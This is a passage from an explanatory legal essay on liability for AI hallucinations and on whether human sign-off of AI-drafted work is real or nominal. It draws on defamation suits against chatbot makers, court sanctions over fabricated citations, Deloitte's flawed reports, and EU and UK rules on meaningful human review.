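In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The ABA Journal reports that ChatGPT falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the case was weak for reasons unrelated to fault. The journalist did not believe the answer, and Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damage.

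But Judge Tracie Cason also found no fault. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make things up. Cason rejected this argument because it would impose strict liability, making OpenAI liable for every false answer no matter how much care it took. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and had none. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) adds that his failure to show negligence also settled the question of actual malice, which is harder to prove. Eric Goldman's blog points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts will judge it.

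A firm that puts the same answer into its own work is in a worse position. The think tank AEI (2025) concluded that if a newspaper printed a chatbot's libel, the victim would have slim odds against the chatbot's maker but better odds against the newspaper. A court can examine the conduct of the newspaper's reporter and editor, and the chatbot's maker had warned them both.

Later plaintiffs have tried to give defendants the missing knowledge by complaining to them. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 false statements that its AI tools allegedly made after Starbuck had sent two warnings to Google's legal department. One of the statements was that several women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Adams did not find Google liable, because at this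 stage the court only had to decide whether Starbuck could conceivably win.

To win at trial, Starbuck will have to show that the particular people at Google who were responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. Those people are hard to identify if nobody approves a chatbot's answers. Adams thought the warnings might have reached the staff who police the AI's output. She also let Starbuck proceed on the theory that Google's AI had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives dislike. She called the theory "sensational" but would not disregard it before the parties had exchanged any evidence.

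In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of a similar suit against Google proceed. The plaintiff, author James Keene, has since alleged that Google's AI-written search summaries kept repeating false claims, including that Keene was serving a life sentence, long after Keene told the company they were wrong (Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026)). If these cases succeed, a company could avoid liability when its chatbot first makes a false claim about a person but be liable if the chatbot keeps repeating it after the company has been told it is false.

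Whether a claimant must prove fault also depends on the remedy they seek. In 2026 a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google and held it directly responsible for AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams, according to UTS (2026). The publishers had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, and ASIS International (2026) reports that Google did not correct the summaries. Under German law, however, a court can order someone to stop making a false statement without finding fault. The publishers would normally have to prove fault to get damages. Google has challenged the ruling (MediaPost, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026).

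### Liability without fault

Vicarious liability is sometimes called strict because an employer can be liable without having done anything wrong, but an employee must still have done something wrong. True strict liability doesn't require wrongdoing by anyone. For example, someone injured by a defective product can usually sue the manufacturer without showing that anyone at the factory was careless.

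The EU has now extended this rule to software, including AI. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract or reduce it because a third party's mistake contributed to the harm. A developer therefore couldn't escape liability by blaming the human in the loop, the tactic Tschider describes. If a hospital's AI software recommends a dangerous dose because of a defect and a nurse approves it, the patient can still claim in full from the software's manufacturer.

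The directive would not help the city. Only natural persons can claim under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exclusions for property and data in professional use. It doesn't compensate pure economic loss, such as the cost of buying the wrong buses. It also treats services differently from products, and a consulting report is a service.

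The directive also does not treat information as a product. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled the same way in 2021, under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Cases in which AI software gives bad advice are harder to classify, because the software is a product even if its answers are not.

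In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law for cases like the city's, the AI Liability Directive, which would have kept the requirement of fault but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claimants now depend on the fault rules of each member state.

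The loss to claimants may be smaller than it sounds. The proposal's preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a human then assessed it and acted, on the ground that such damage is traceable to the human. That exclusion would probably have applied to the bus report.

### Proposals to close the gap

One proposal is to treat an AI system as an employee. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, argued in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that a corporation should be liable for an algorithm as it is for its employees if it substantially controls the algorithm and seeks to benefit from it. The advantage is that a firm wouldn't reduce its liability by replacing people with software. If a human analyst had invented the battery study, the firm would have been vicariously liable, and it seems odd that the city should have a harder case because software did the analyst's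 job.

Vicarious liability requires a wrong, so a court would have to decide what counts as wrongful conduct by a machine. If it compared the output with what a competent human would have produced, nearly every invented source would count as negligence, and the firm would in effect be strictly liable, as Cason feared in *Walters*. Defenders of treating software as an employee can reply that employers already pay for lapses they could not have prevented, and that a firm whose AI makes fewer errors than its staff did would still face fewer claims. This reply works well for negligence, but not for actual malice or the kind of knowledge at issue in *Quoine*, because calling software an employee doesn't give it a state of mind.

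The proposal would also put the cost on the deployer, which often knows little about how the system works. Tschider instead proposes a statute that would move liability from the human in the loop to those who design, test and govern the system, and would let injured people sue. But developers don't control how a consulting firm uses a general-purpose model, and a developer that had to pay for every report a firm issued without reading might reasonably refuse to sell to consulting firms. A more direct solution would be to make deployers strictly liable for certain uses, such as paid professional advice. The objection is that clients would pay for this protection through higher fees, including clients who would rather accept the risk for a cheaper report.

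In July 2026 Delaware officials proposed a legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). An injured person could then sue the firm itself, but whether they could collect anything would depend on how much money or insurance the law required it to hold.

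### Whether an insurer will pay

The same is true of ordinary firms, and some insurers are limiting their coverage of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies typically cover injury, property damage and some defamation claims. The city's claim would fall under the consulting firm's professional liability policy instead. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for policies of that kind, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. By July 2026 Claims Journal was reporting that insurers' interest in AI exclusions was growing.

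An exclusion that broad would apply even if a person had approved the work, because the claim would still arise from the use of AI. Human approval could matter under a narrower policy. Before agreeing to cover the firm, an insurer might ask whether a person reviews all AI-generated work. If the firm says yes but its partners approve reports without reading them, the insurer may have grounds to refuse the claim. The city would then have a good case against a firm that can't pay, and might pursue the partner's personal assets, such as their house.

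## What professionals certify when they sign AI-drafted work

Unlike the partner who clicked "approve" on the bus report, a lawyer who files a document in an American federal court makes a formal promise about it, including about what the lawyer did before filing. Judges have now applied that promise to hundreds of AI-drafted documents, so court filings are a good place to see how much assurance a signature on such work provides.

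### What a signature on a court filing certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign each pleading and motion in their own name. Whoever presents the document to the court certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe its legal arguments have support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. They also certify that its factual claims have supporting evidence, or probably will, and that they aren't filing it for an improper purpose such as delay.

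Bankruptcy courts have their own version of Rule 11, Rule 9011, which the judge in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court's *In re Marla C. Martin* (2025) treated as "essentially identical". Both rules apply even if nobody signs a separate statement about AI. In *Gladstone Nupeutics*, Marum (2025) dealt with a lawyer who had filed a motion without checking any of its AI-generated citations. The judge wrote that the lawyer, by filing the motion, had certified that existing law supported it.

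The lawyer therefore certifies both the document and their own checking of it. Token approval makes the certification of checking false even if every citation turns out to be correct. Courts have disagreed about whether that alone deserves punishment. In 1994 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld sanctions against two lawyers who had copied another lawyer's complaint without investigating it, and held that the merits of the complaint did not excuse them. Two years later the appeals court in San Francisco held that lawyers could not be sanctioned solely for failing to investigate a complaint that was well-founded. The dispute rarely matters in practice, because hardly anyone investigates how a lawyer prepared a sound brief.

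Whether an inquiry is reasonable depends on the case. The committee that revised Rule 11 in 1983 mentioned factors such as how much time the signer had and whether they relied on another member of the bar. This leaves room for a partner to rely on an associate's research. But in *Park v. Kim*, a 2024 case about a fake citation from ChatGPT, the federal appeals court in New York said lawyers must at least "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of, the legal authorities" they rely on.

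The rule's treatment of firms has also changed. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that a judge could sanction only the individual who signed, reasoning that the rule was meant to impress on signers a personal responsibility they could not delegate. A 1993 amendment made the firm jointly responsible except in "exceptional circumstances".

A firm's ban on careless AI use doesn't seem to count as an exceptional circumstance. In *Martin*, a lawyer named Thomas Nield cited four cases from ChatGPT, none of which existed as he described them. His firm, Semrad, told the judge that it strictly prohibited AI legal research without manual verification. The judge noted that Semrad hadn't explained how it told its lawyers about this rule, and ordered Nield and the firm to pay $5,500 jointly. Holding the firm responsible seems right, because a firm that could avoid the penalty by pointing to its policy would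 have less reason to make sure its lawyers followed it.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's most prestigious law firms, had a much more developed policy. In April 2026 it was acting for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a British Virgin Islands company in a Cambodian conglomerate. American prosecutors have charged the group's founder, Chen Zhi, over alleged forced labour and investment fraud, PYMNTS reports, and the group has denied wrongdoing. The liquidators wanted an American bankruptcy court to recognise the foreign proceedings and protect the company's assets in the meantime. On 9 April the firm filed an emergency motion for this temporary protection, some of it without notice to the other side.

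The opposing lawyers from Boies Schiller Flexner found errors in the motion and told Sullivan & Cromwell. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who leads the liquidators' legal team, learned of the errors on Thursday 16 April. He telephoned Boies Schiller on Friday to thank them and apologise, and wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn on Saturday. In the letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), Sullivan & Cromwell admits that the motion contained AI hallucinations.

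According to Dietderich, the firm's lawyers can't use generative AI until they have completed two training modules, which tell them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual requires them to check every citation they get from an AI program, but in this case they had not followed the policy. The firm's separate review of citations, whatever their origin, missed the AI's errors as well as others that seemed to be human mistakes.

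Press accounts differ on the number of errors. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports 42 in the motion, while Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) reports roughly 40 across several filings. The schedule attached to the letter has 42 entries, some with more than one correction. Only 21 entries concern the emergency motion, and the rest concern five other documents, which the firm says contain no AI-related errors.

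Some of the corrections are trivial, such as a capital letter in a quotation. Others change the volume, page and year of a case, or replace a supposed quotation with a paraphrase. The most serious may be in paragraph 59, where the motion had quoted section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code as permitting relief "on an ex parte basis", meaning without hearing the other side. The subsection does not contain those words. It prevents the court from blocking police or regulatory action. The misquotation matters because a judge who is asked to act before the opponent can reply has to rely more than usual on the applicant's lawyers.

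If half of the entries in the schedule have nothing to do with AI, as the firm says, then its review was also missing ordinary mistakes. One of the errors it blames on people was a pair of wrong subtitles for reports by the United Nations human rights office and Amnesty International. People do misremember subtitles, but language models also produce plausible subtitles that don't exist.

Dietderich was quick to write "I take responsibility", but the letter doesn't identify who used the AI or who reviewed the citations, or explain how the reviewers missed so much. It also doesn't name the tool, as Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* points out. In Bovens's terms, the court had an actor willing to answer but received little explanation of the conduct. Judge Glenn could have demanded a fuller explanation. No ruling sanctioning the firm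 appears to have followed.

### From Mata to Flycatcher

*Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawsuit against an airline over a knee injury, made lawyers aware of the problem. Steven Schwartz researched a brief with ChatGPT in 2023 but was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. LoDuca had not read any of the cases it cited, and several did not exist. When the airline's lawyers said they could not find them, Schwartz and LoDuca stood by the citations and filed purported copies of the opinions, also from ChatGPT. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to the judges named on the invented opinions.

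LoDuca was plainly an approver, since the court needed an admitted lawyer's name and he supplied it. A Delaware lawyer in a similar position recently fared better. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a case in which three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but the magistrate judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for it anyway. The judge apparently gave some weight to how little chance local counsel had had to check it.

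The harshest result so far came in February 2026, when Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered judgment against Affable Avenue LLC because of what its lawyer, Steven Feldman, had filed. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a toy company had sued Affable and other sellers for trademark infringement and other wrongs. Feldman asked the court to dismiss the claims against Affable in June 2025. By his own count, 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist.

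Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, noticed the errors within two days, sent Feldman a list of them, and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman instead asked MacMull to check a new draft, and claimed to have told the court about the problem when he hadn't. After MacMull reported the problem, Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. Feldman's response compared legal writing to the work of scribes in the ancient library of Ashurbanipal and misattributed a quotation to *Mata*. In August, with a hearing on sanctions approaching, he filed another brief with another nonexistent case.

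Feldman testified that he had put the first brief through three rounds of review by AI programs, and suggested that the programs had introduced the false citations. Failla did not believe him, but she held that his account would not have helped him anyway, because he still had not read the cases. She also found bad faith, which courts in New York require before they sanction a lawyer on their own initiative. Feldman either knew that his method would probably produce false citations or consciously avoided finding out. This standard resembles wilful blindness, and it would cover a signer who deliberately avoids checking.

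Affable lost its case by default, with damages to be set later. Rule 11 does not allow a judge to fine a client for its lawyer's unsupported legal arguments. But Failla also relied on the court's inherent powers to enter the default judgment, which could cost Affable far more than a fine. She had considered lesser sanctions and cited the old principle that lawyers' actions bind their clients. It is still uncomfortable that the heaviest penalty for a false certification fell on a company that didn't make it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) presumes that Affable's remedy is to sue Feldman for malpractice.

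Sullivan & Cromwell and Feldman both put their names to citations that nobody had properly checked, and their outcomes differed largely because of what they did next. The firm corrected its motion nine days after filing, whereas Feldman repeated the offence after being warned and gave evasive answers under oath. In *Martin*, too, the judge chose a lower fine because Nield and his firm had been candid. Courts need to reward candour so that lawyers don't hide their mistakes. But a large firm may learn from these cases mainly to apologise quickly, when the rule is supposed to make lawyers check before they file.

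### How often this happens

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a database of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly number fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think the total is large, all things considered.

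The number of cases in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* doesn't measure how often lawyers sign without checking. The database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It omits false citations that nobody noticed and correct ones that nobody read. If the tools improve faster than lawyers' habits, the number of cases will fall while the number of false certifications stays the same or rises.

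Better tools will also make Feldman's method look less absurd. A program connected to a good legal database can already confirm that a case exists and that a quotation matches, probably more reliably than a tired associate. A lawyer who used one might fairly claim to have made a reasonable inquiry into whether the case is real. It is harder to confirm that the case supports the argument, and under *Park* the lawyer still has to read it. Partners often accept an associate's word on this, but the associate has usually read the case, can answer the partner's questions, and could lose their licence.

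### Deloitte's reports

Consultants have no equivalent of Rule 11. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a Deloitte report reviewing a computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Deloitte's promises to the government about the report depended on the contract, worth about A$440,000, and on what a client would expect from a firm with Deloitte's reputation.

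Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, then noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book Rudge had never heard of. Paoli reported that it also included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. In October the department published a revised version that left out the invented material and disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used a generative AI model. Deloitte agreed to give up the last instalment of its fee, and its own inquiry reportedly attributed the problem to human error.

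That explanation is the reverse of Air Canada's, since the blame falls on people rather than the machine. It is also true of almost any error that gets through a review, because somebody could have checked and did not. The client can't tell whether the next report will be more reliable without knowing which people erred and whether they had time to do better.

The late disclosure mattered less than the failure to verify the report, because a firm that had verified it would have had little to admit. New York's state courts have allowed lawyers to use AI without disclosing it since June 2026, but lawyers must independently verify that their filings contain no fabricated material, according to LexBlog. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) describes a similar approach in the bankruptcy court that received Sullivan & Cromwell's motion. Disclosure lets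 a client decide to check the footnotes, but the client has paid the firm to do that.

A similar case emerged in Canada in November 2025, when The Independent, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, found false citations in a health workforce plan for which the province had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million. Deloitte said that it had used AI only for a small number of citations, and stood by its recommendations. It had said much the same in Australia. This may be true, but any recommendation that relied on a nonexistent source has lost some of its support, and if none did, the citations served to make the report look better researched than it was.

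A court can look up the law, so a lawyer's bad citation doesn't have to decide a case. The city in the bus example had no similar way to check the battery figure, and no opponent was looking for errors in the consultants' footnotes. Boies Schiller had a professional interest in finding errors, but the errors in Deloitte's Australian report were discovered because an academic happened to know the field.

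### What a professional may delegate

Rule 11 does not specify how much of the work behind a signature other people may do. An English dispute over legal fees has produced a fuller answer. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys hired another firm, Goldsmith Bowers, to sue two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, to recover fees. Goldsmith Bowers's head of commercial litigation, Peter Middleton, signed the particulars of claim. Taylor Wessing's *Who can do what in litigation* (2026) explains that Middleton did not have a practising certificate. Conducting litigation without authorisation is a crime in England.

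In September 2025 the High Court decided that an unauthorised person could help a solicitor conduct litigation but could not conduct it, even under a solicitor's supervision. This alarmed much of the profession, because many firms relied on experienced staff who were not authorised to litigate. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives, which represents many of these staff, appealed and won on 31 March 2026. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal confirms unauthorised individuals can lawfully perform tasks*, the Court of Appeal held that an unauthorised person may carry out even the tasks that amount to conducting litigation. The law then treats the authorised solicitor as conducting the litigation, provided the solicitor keeps responsibility and exercises proper direction, management, supervision and control.

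In the chatbot cases, the company was responsible for the output whether or not anyone supervised it. Under *Mazur*, delegation is lawful only if the solicitor both takes responsibility for the work and controls it. Bristol Law Society's *Mazur* warns that nominal supervision isn't enough and that poor supervision can still lead to criminal liability. How much supervision is needed depends on the circumstances, and the court left the details to regulators. A solicitor doesn't necessarily have to approve every letter.

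*Mazur* was about people, and its application to AI is uncertain. An AI system can't hold a practising certificate or commit the offence of litigating without one. But a solicitor who lets software draft and issue claims faces much the same question about control, and the answer will matter to firms such as Garfield.Law, which is built around AI. The supervision that suits Middleton may not suit an AI system. A supervisor can leave an experienced colleague alone for much of the day because the colleague knows when to ask for help. When an AI system invents a case, the text often reads as confidently as it would for a real one, so the supervisor has to find the error without any warning.

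### What the remedies achieve

Court sanctions are the consequence most closely tied to the certification. Under Rule 11, they may go no further than deterrence requires, which keeps most of them small. The highest fine that the judge in *Martin* found in similar cases was $15,000, which a large firm might earn from a few hours of a team's work. Paying the other side's legal costs can be more expensive. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes an order requiring a lawyer who appears to be Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed him. Neither the fines nor the payments for legal costs go to the lawyer's own client.

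Professional discipline can do more damage to a person's career, because a regulator can suspend or remove their right to practise. The regulator can also examine how a firm supervises its staff, as well as the faulty document itself. Nield reported himself to the Illinois disciplinary body. According to LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026), the international law firm Pinsent Masons referred itself to the solicitors' regulator in England in May 2026 after hallucinated material reached a court, and three of its solicitors face the same regulator. Management consultants need no licence, so the partner in the bus example does not face this risk unless they also belong to a regulated profession such as accounting.

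A refund does go to the client, who can often get one without proving negligence because the firm has an interest in ending the matter quietly. But it is limited to the price of the work. If the city paid $300,000 for its report and the battery error costs it $5 million, a full refund would cover 6 percent of the loss.

Professionals can lose their reputation without any finding of fault. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin said that a lawyer caught with hallucinated citations has their credibility "in tatters", although some still win because they were right on the merits. The damage is greatest for a firm that charges for meticulous work. Above the Law noted with some relish that Sullivan & Cromwell advises OpenAI on the "safe and ethical deployment" of AI. A little-known consultancy with a single municipal client may suffer little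 damage, especially if the client doesn't want to publicize that it bought 200 buses based on an invented study.

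## Laws that give legal effect to human review

In the city's lawsuit, the partner's review of the bus report is evidence of whether the firm took care. Under some other laws, human review determines whether a duty applies or whether a firm may act. A publisher can leave the label off AI-written text if a person has reviewed it, and a lender can avoid a near-ban on automated decisions if an employee takes a real part in them. Because these laws reward human review, they also give firms a reason to claim reviews that hardly happened. Courts and regulators therefore need a way to tell real reviews from nominal ones.

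### A reviewer instead of a label

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. If a deployer publishes AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, it must disclose that AI was involved. This duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The same paragraph requires labels on deepfakes, and human review does not remove that duty.

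The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "public interest" broadly, to include public administration, health, the environment and many economic matters. An AI-manipulated report for investors on a listed company's website needs a label unless someone reviews it, but a consultant's advice to a client on complying with regulations does not. If the city in our example were in the EU, the bus report would probably not need a label either, as long as only the city received it. That might change if the firm knew the city would put the report on its website, as the Australian government did with Deloitte's. The firm would be a deployer, but the city would not, because it had no authority over the AI system.

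The Commission defines human review as a "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The review must at least include checking the facts. Correcting grammar doesn't count, nor does having an editorial policy, running the text through another AI system, or "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement". The partner who skimmed the bus report would fail this test, and so would Steven Feldman, the lawyer who had AI programs review his brief three times. A firm also loses the exemption if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off.

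Few legal texts distinguish substantive review from token approval this clearly, although the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means. Finding out which kind of review took place is much harder. Companies can show that they comply by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). Signatories that aren't already subject to media standards must adopt a policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures for review, but they don't have to document individual reviews.

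The Commission says authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the code. A regulator who suspects that nobody read a particular article might therefore find a sound policy and an editor's name, but no record of a review. The policy alone doesn't satisfy the Commission's test, so the regulator could still question the editor, who may not remember one article among hundreds. The code's drafters presumably wanted to spare small publishers the paperwork, but as a result honest and dishonest publishers can produce the same evidence.

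A publisher can always label a text instead of reviewing it. The label costs almost nothing, and the EU supplies free icons, but readers may trust a labelled text less. For a firm that sells its expertise, the cheapest option is to omit the label and barely review the text. The firm would risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but only if the violation were noticed. Readers can't tell whether an expert checked an unlabelled text or nobody reviewed it. However, a publisher that relies on the exemption should make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them, so readers can ask.

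### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Refusing someone a loan or a job would usually qualify. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on the contract or on consent, it must also let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

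The word "solely" in Article 22 gives human review its legal effect. If an employee takes a real part in the decision, the article doesn't apply, and the person affected loses both the prohibition and these safeguards. If approving a refusal without looking at it counted as taking part, a loan applicant refused that way could be worse off than one refused openly by a machine. In their guidelines on Article 22, European data protection authorities say that a firm can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

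A German case tested how much the human contributes. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score but, citing trade secrecy, would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. If that were right, OQ would have had no way to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender generally doesn't know how the score works.

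The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a firm can breach it even if nobody invokes the right.

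The court relied on the finding that the bank's employees almost never overruled the score, and didn't ask whether they were competent or had the authority to do so. Firms will find it hard to get around this test with job titles and written policies, because it depends on what happens across thousands of decisions. But employees will also agree nearly every time with a system that is nearly always right. Suppose one in a hundred of the software's refusals is wrong. Among 200 refusals, a perfect reviewer would overturn two on average, and a reviewer who never looks would overturn none. There is a 13 percent chance that the 200 contain no mistakes, in which case the two reviewers would have identical records. To tell them apart reliably, a regulator would need many more cases, or some cases in which it already knew the right answer.

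### Uber's risk team

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether human review had really happened before Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts for fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said its software had flagged the drivers by applying dozens of rules, and two members of an operational risk team had then made the final decision. Uber's protocols required the team to consider other facts besides the software's information.

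In 2021 a lower court had accepted this account because the drivers had not contested it, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven, according to EU Law Analysis (2021). On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal ruled for three of the four drivers. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that it had not shown that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures showing that the team had spoken to suspended drivers before deciding whether to make their deactivation permanent. The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview with them first, which made real human involvement plausible.

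The court had some reason to give the interview so much weight. A driver can explain that a suspicious detour was due to a closed road, while a reviewer who sees only the software's data may repeat the software's reasoning. The Dutch data protection authority has since taken a similar position in its 2025 guidance, where it expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Still, an interviewer can read from a script, and a careful analyst can clear a driver from the records alone. The burden of proof probably mattered more than the interview. The court expected Uber to prove what its risk team had done, since only Uber knew, and the protocols weren't enough to prove it.

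Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, also argued in the linked cases that explaining their fraud detection would reveal trade secrets and help people evade it. Fountain Court (2023), the London chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, reports that the court found the companies' refusal to explain disproportionate. Drivers could hardly contest a decision without an explanation of it.

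In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The French regulator CNIL, in *Automated decisions* (2026), attributes the fine to "the complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud and deactivated them, temporarily or permanently, for low ratings.

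Uber has appealed the fine. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But the fine covers temporary suspensions and other years as well, and the regulator based it on Uber's turnover.

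Because the regulator found no human involvement, the fine is little help in judging how much would have been enough. It does show that the timing of a review matters. Uber's policies let drivers dispute a suspension, but by then they have lost income. A review that happens only after a driver complains is an appeal, because the suspension has already taken effect without anyone approving it.

Some automated decisions happen too fast for a person to approve each one. In the Dutch collective action *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), a foundation argues that Uber breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay for each ride and chooses which driver to offer it to. Uber could not sensibly hire people to approve every fare. The foundation denies that any of the legal exceptions applies. If it wins, Uber would have to show that one does or change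 how it sets pay.

### Britain's test and the EU's proposed amendment

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 writes the distinction into statute. It treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", but it lets the government specify by regulation what does or doesn't count. The British test is close in substance to the one the Amsterdam court applied.

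The larger change is that since February 2026 British firms have been able to make most significant decisions without any human involvement, if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender that doesn't want to review applications can therefore admit this and provide the safeguards, so it gains less from pretending to review them. Its customers are more likely to learn how it really decided their applications, but they are also more likely to receive a wrong refusal before any human has seen it.

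The EU may move partly in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which firms may automate decisions, instead of a right not to be subject to them. A firm could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. This would make it easier for an online lender to automate loan refusals. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so courts would still have to decide when human involvement is real, though the answer would matter less.

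### Decisions reserved for clinicians

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI or other software "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide that a treatment isn't necessary. Insurers can apparently still let software approve requests, which makes sense because patients are rarely harmed by treatment their own doctor recommended.

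Under the law, whether a review is substantive depends partly on the reviewer's qualifications and partly on what they consider. The clinician must review the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A dermatologist would probably not be qualified to approve the refusal of a heart operation, and a cardiologist who read only the software's recommendation would not have reviewed enough.

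It is easy to check whether a clinician is licensed, but not whether they read the patient's records. The Cigna doctors whose rapid claim denials led to lawsuits were licensed too. The law sets no minimum time for a review, and California already reserved these denials for clinicians before the law passed. Even so, the law stops insurers from arguing that software may make the decision if a clinician wrote its rules. It also gives regulators specific questions to ask, such as whether the clinician opened the patient's records before signing.

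### Oversight of high-risk systems

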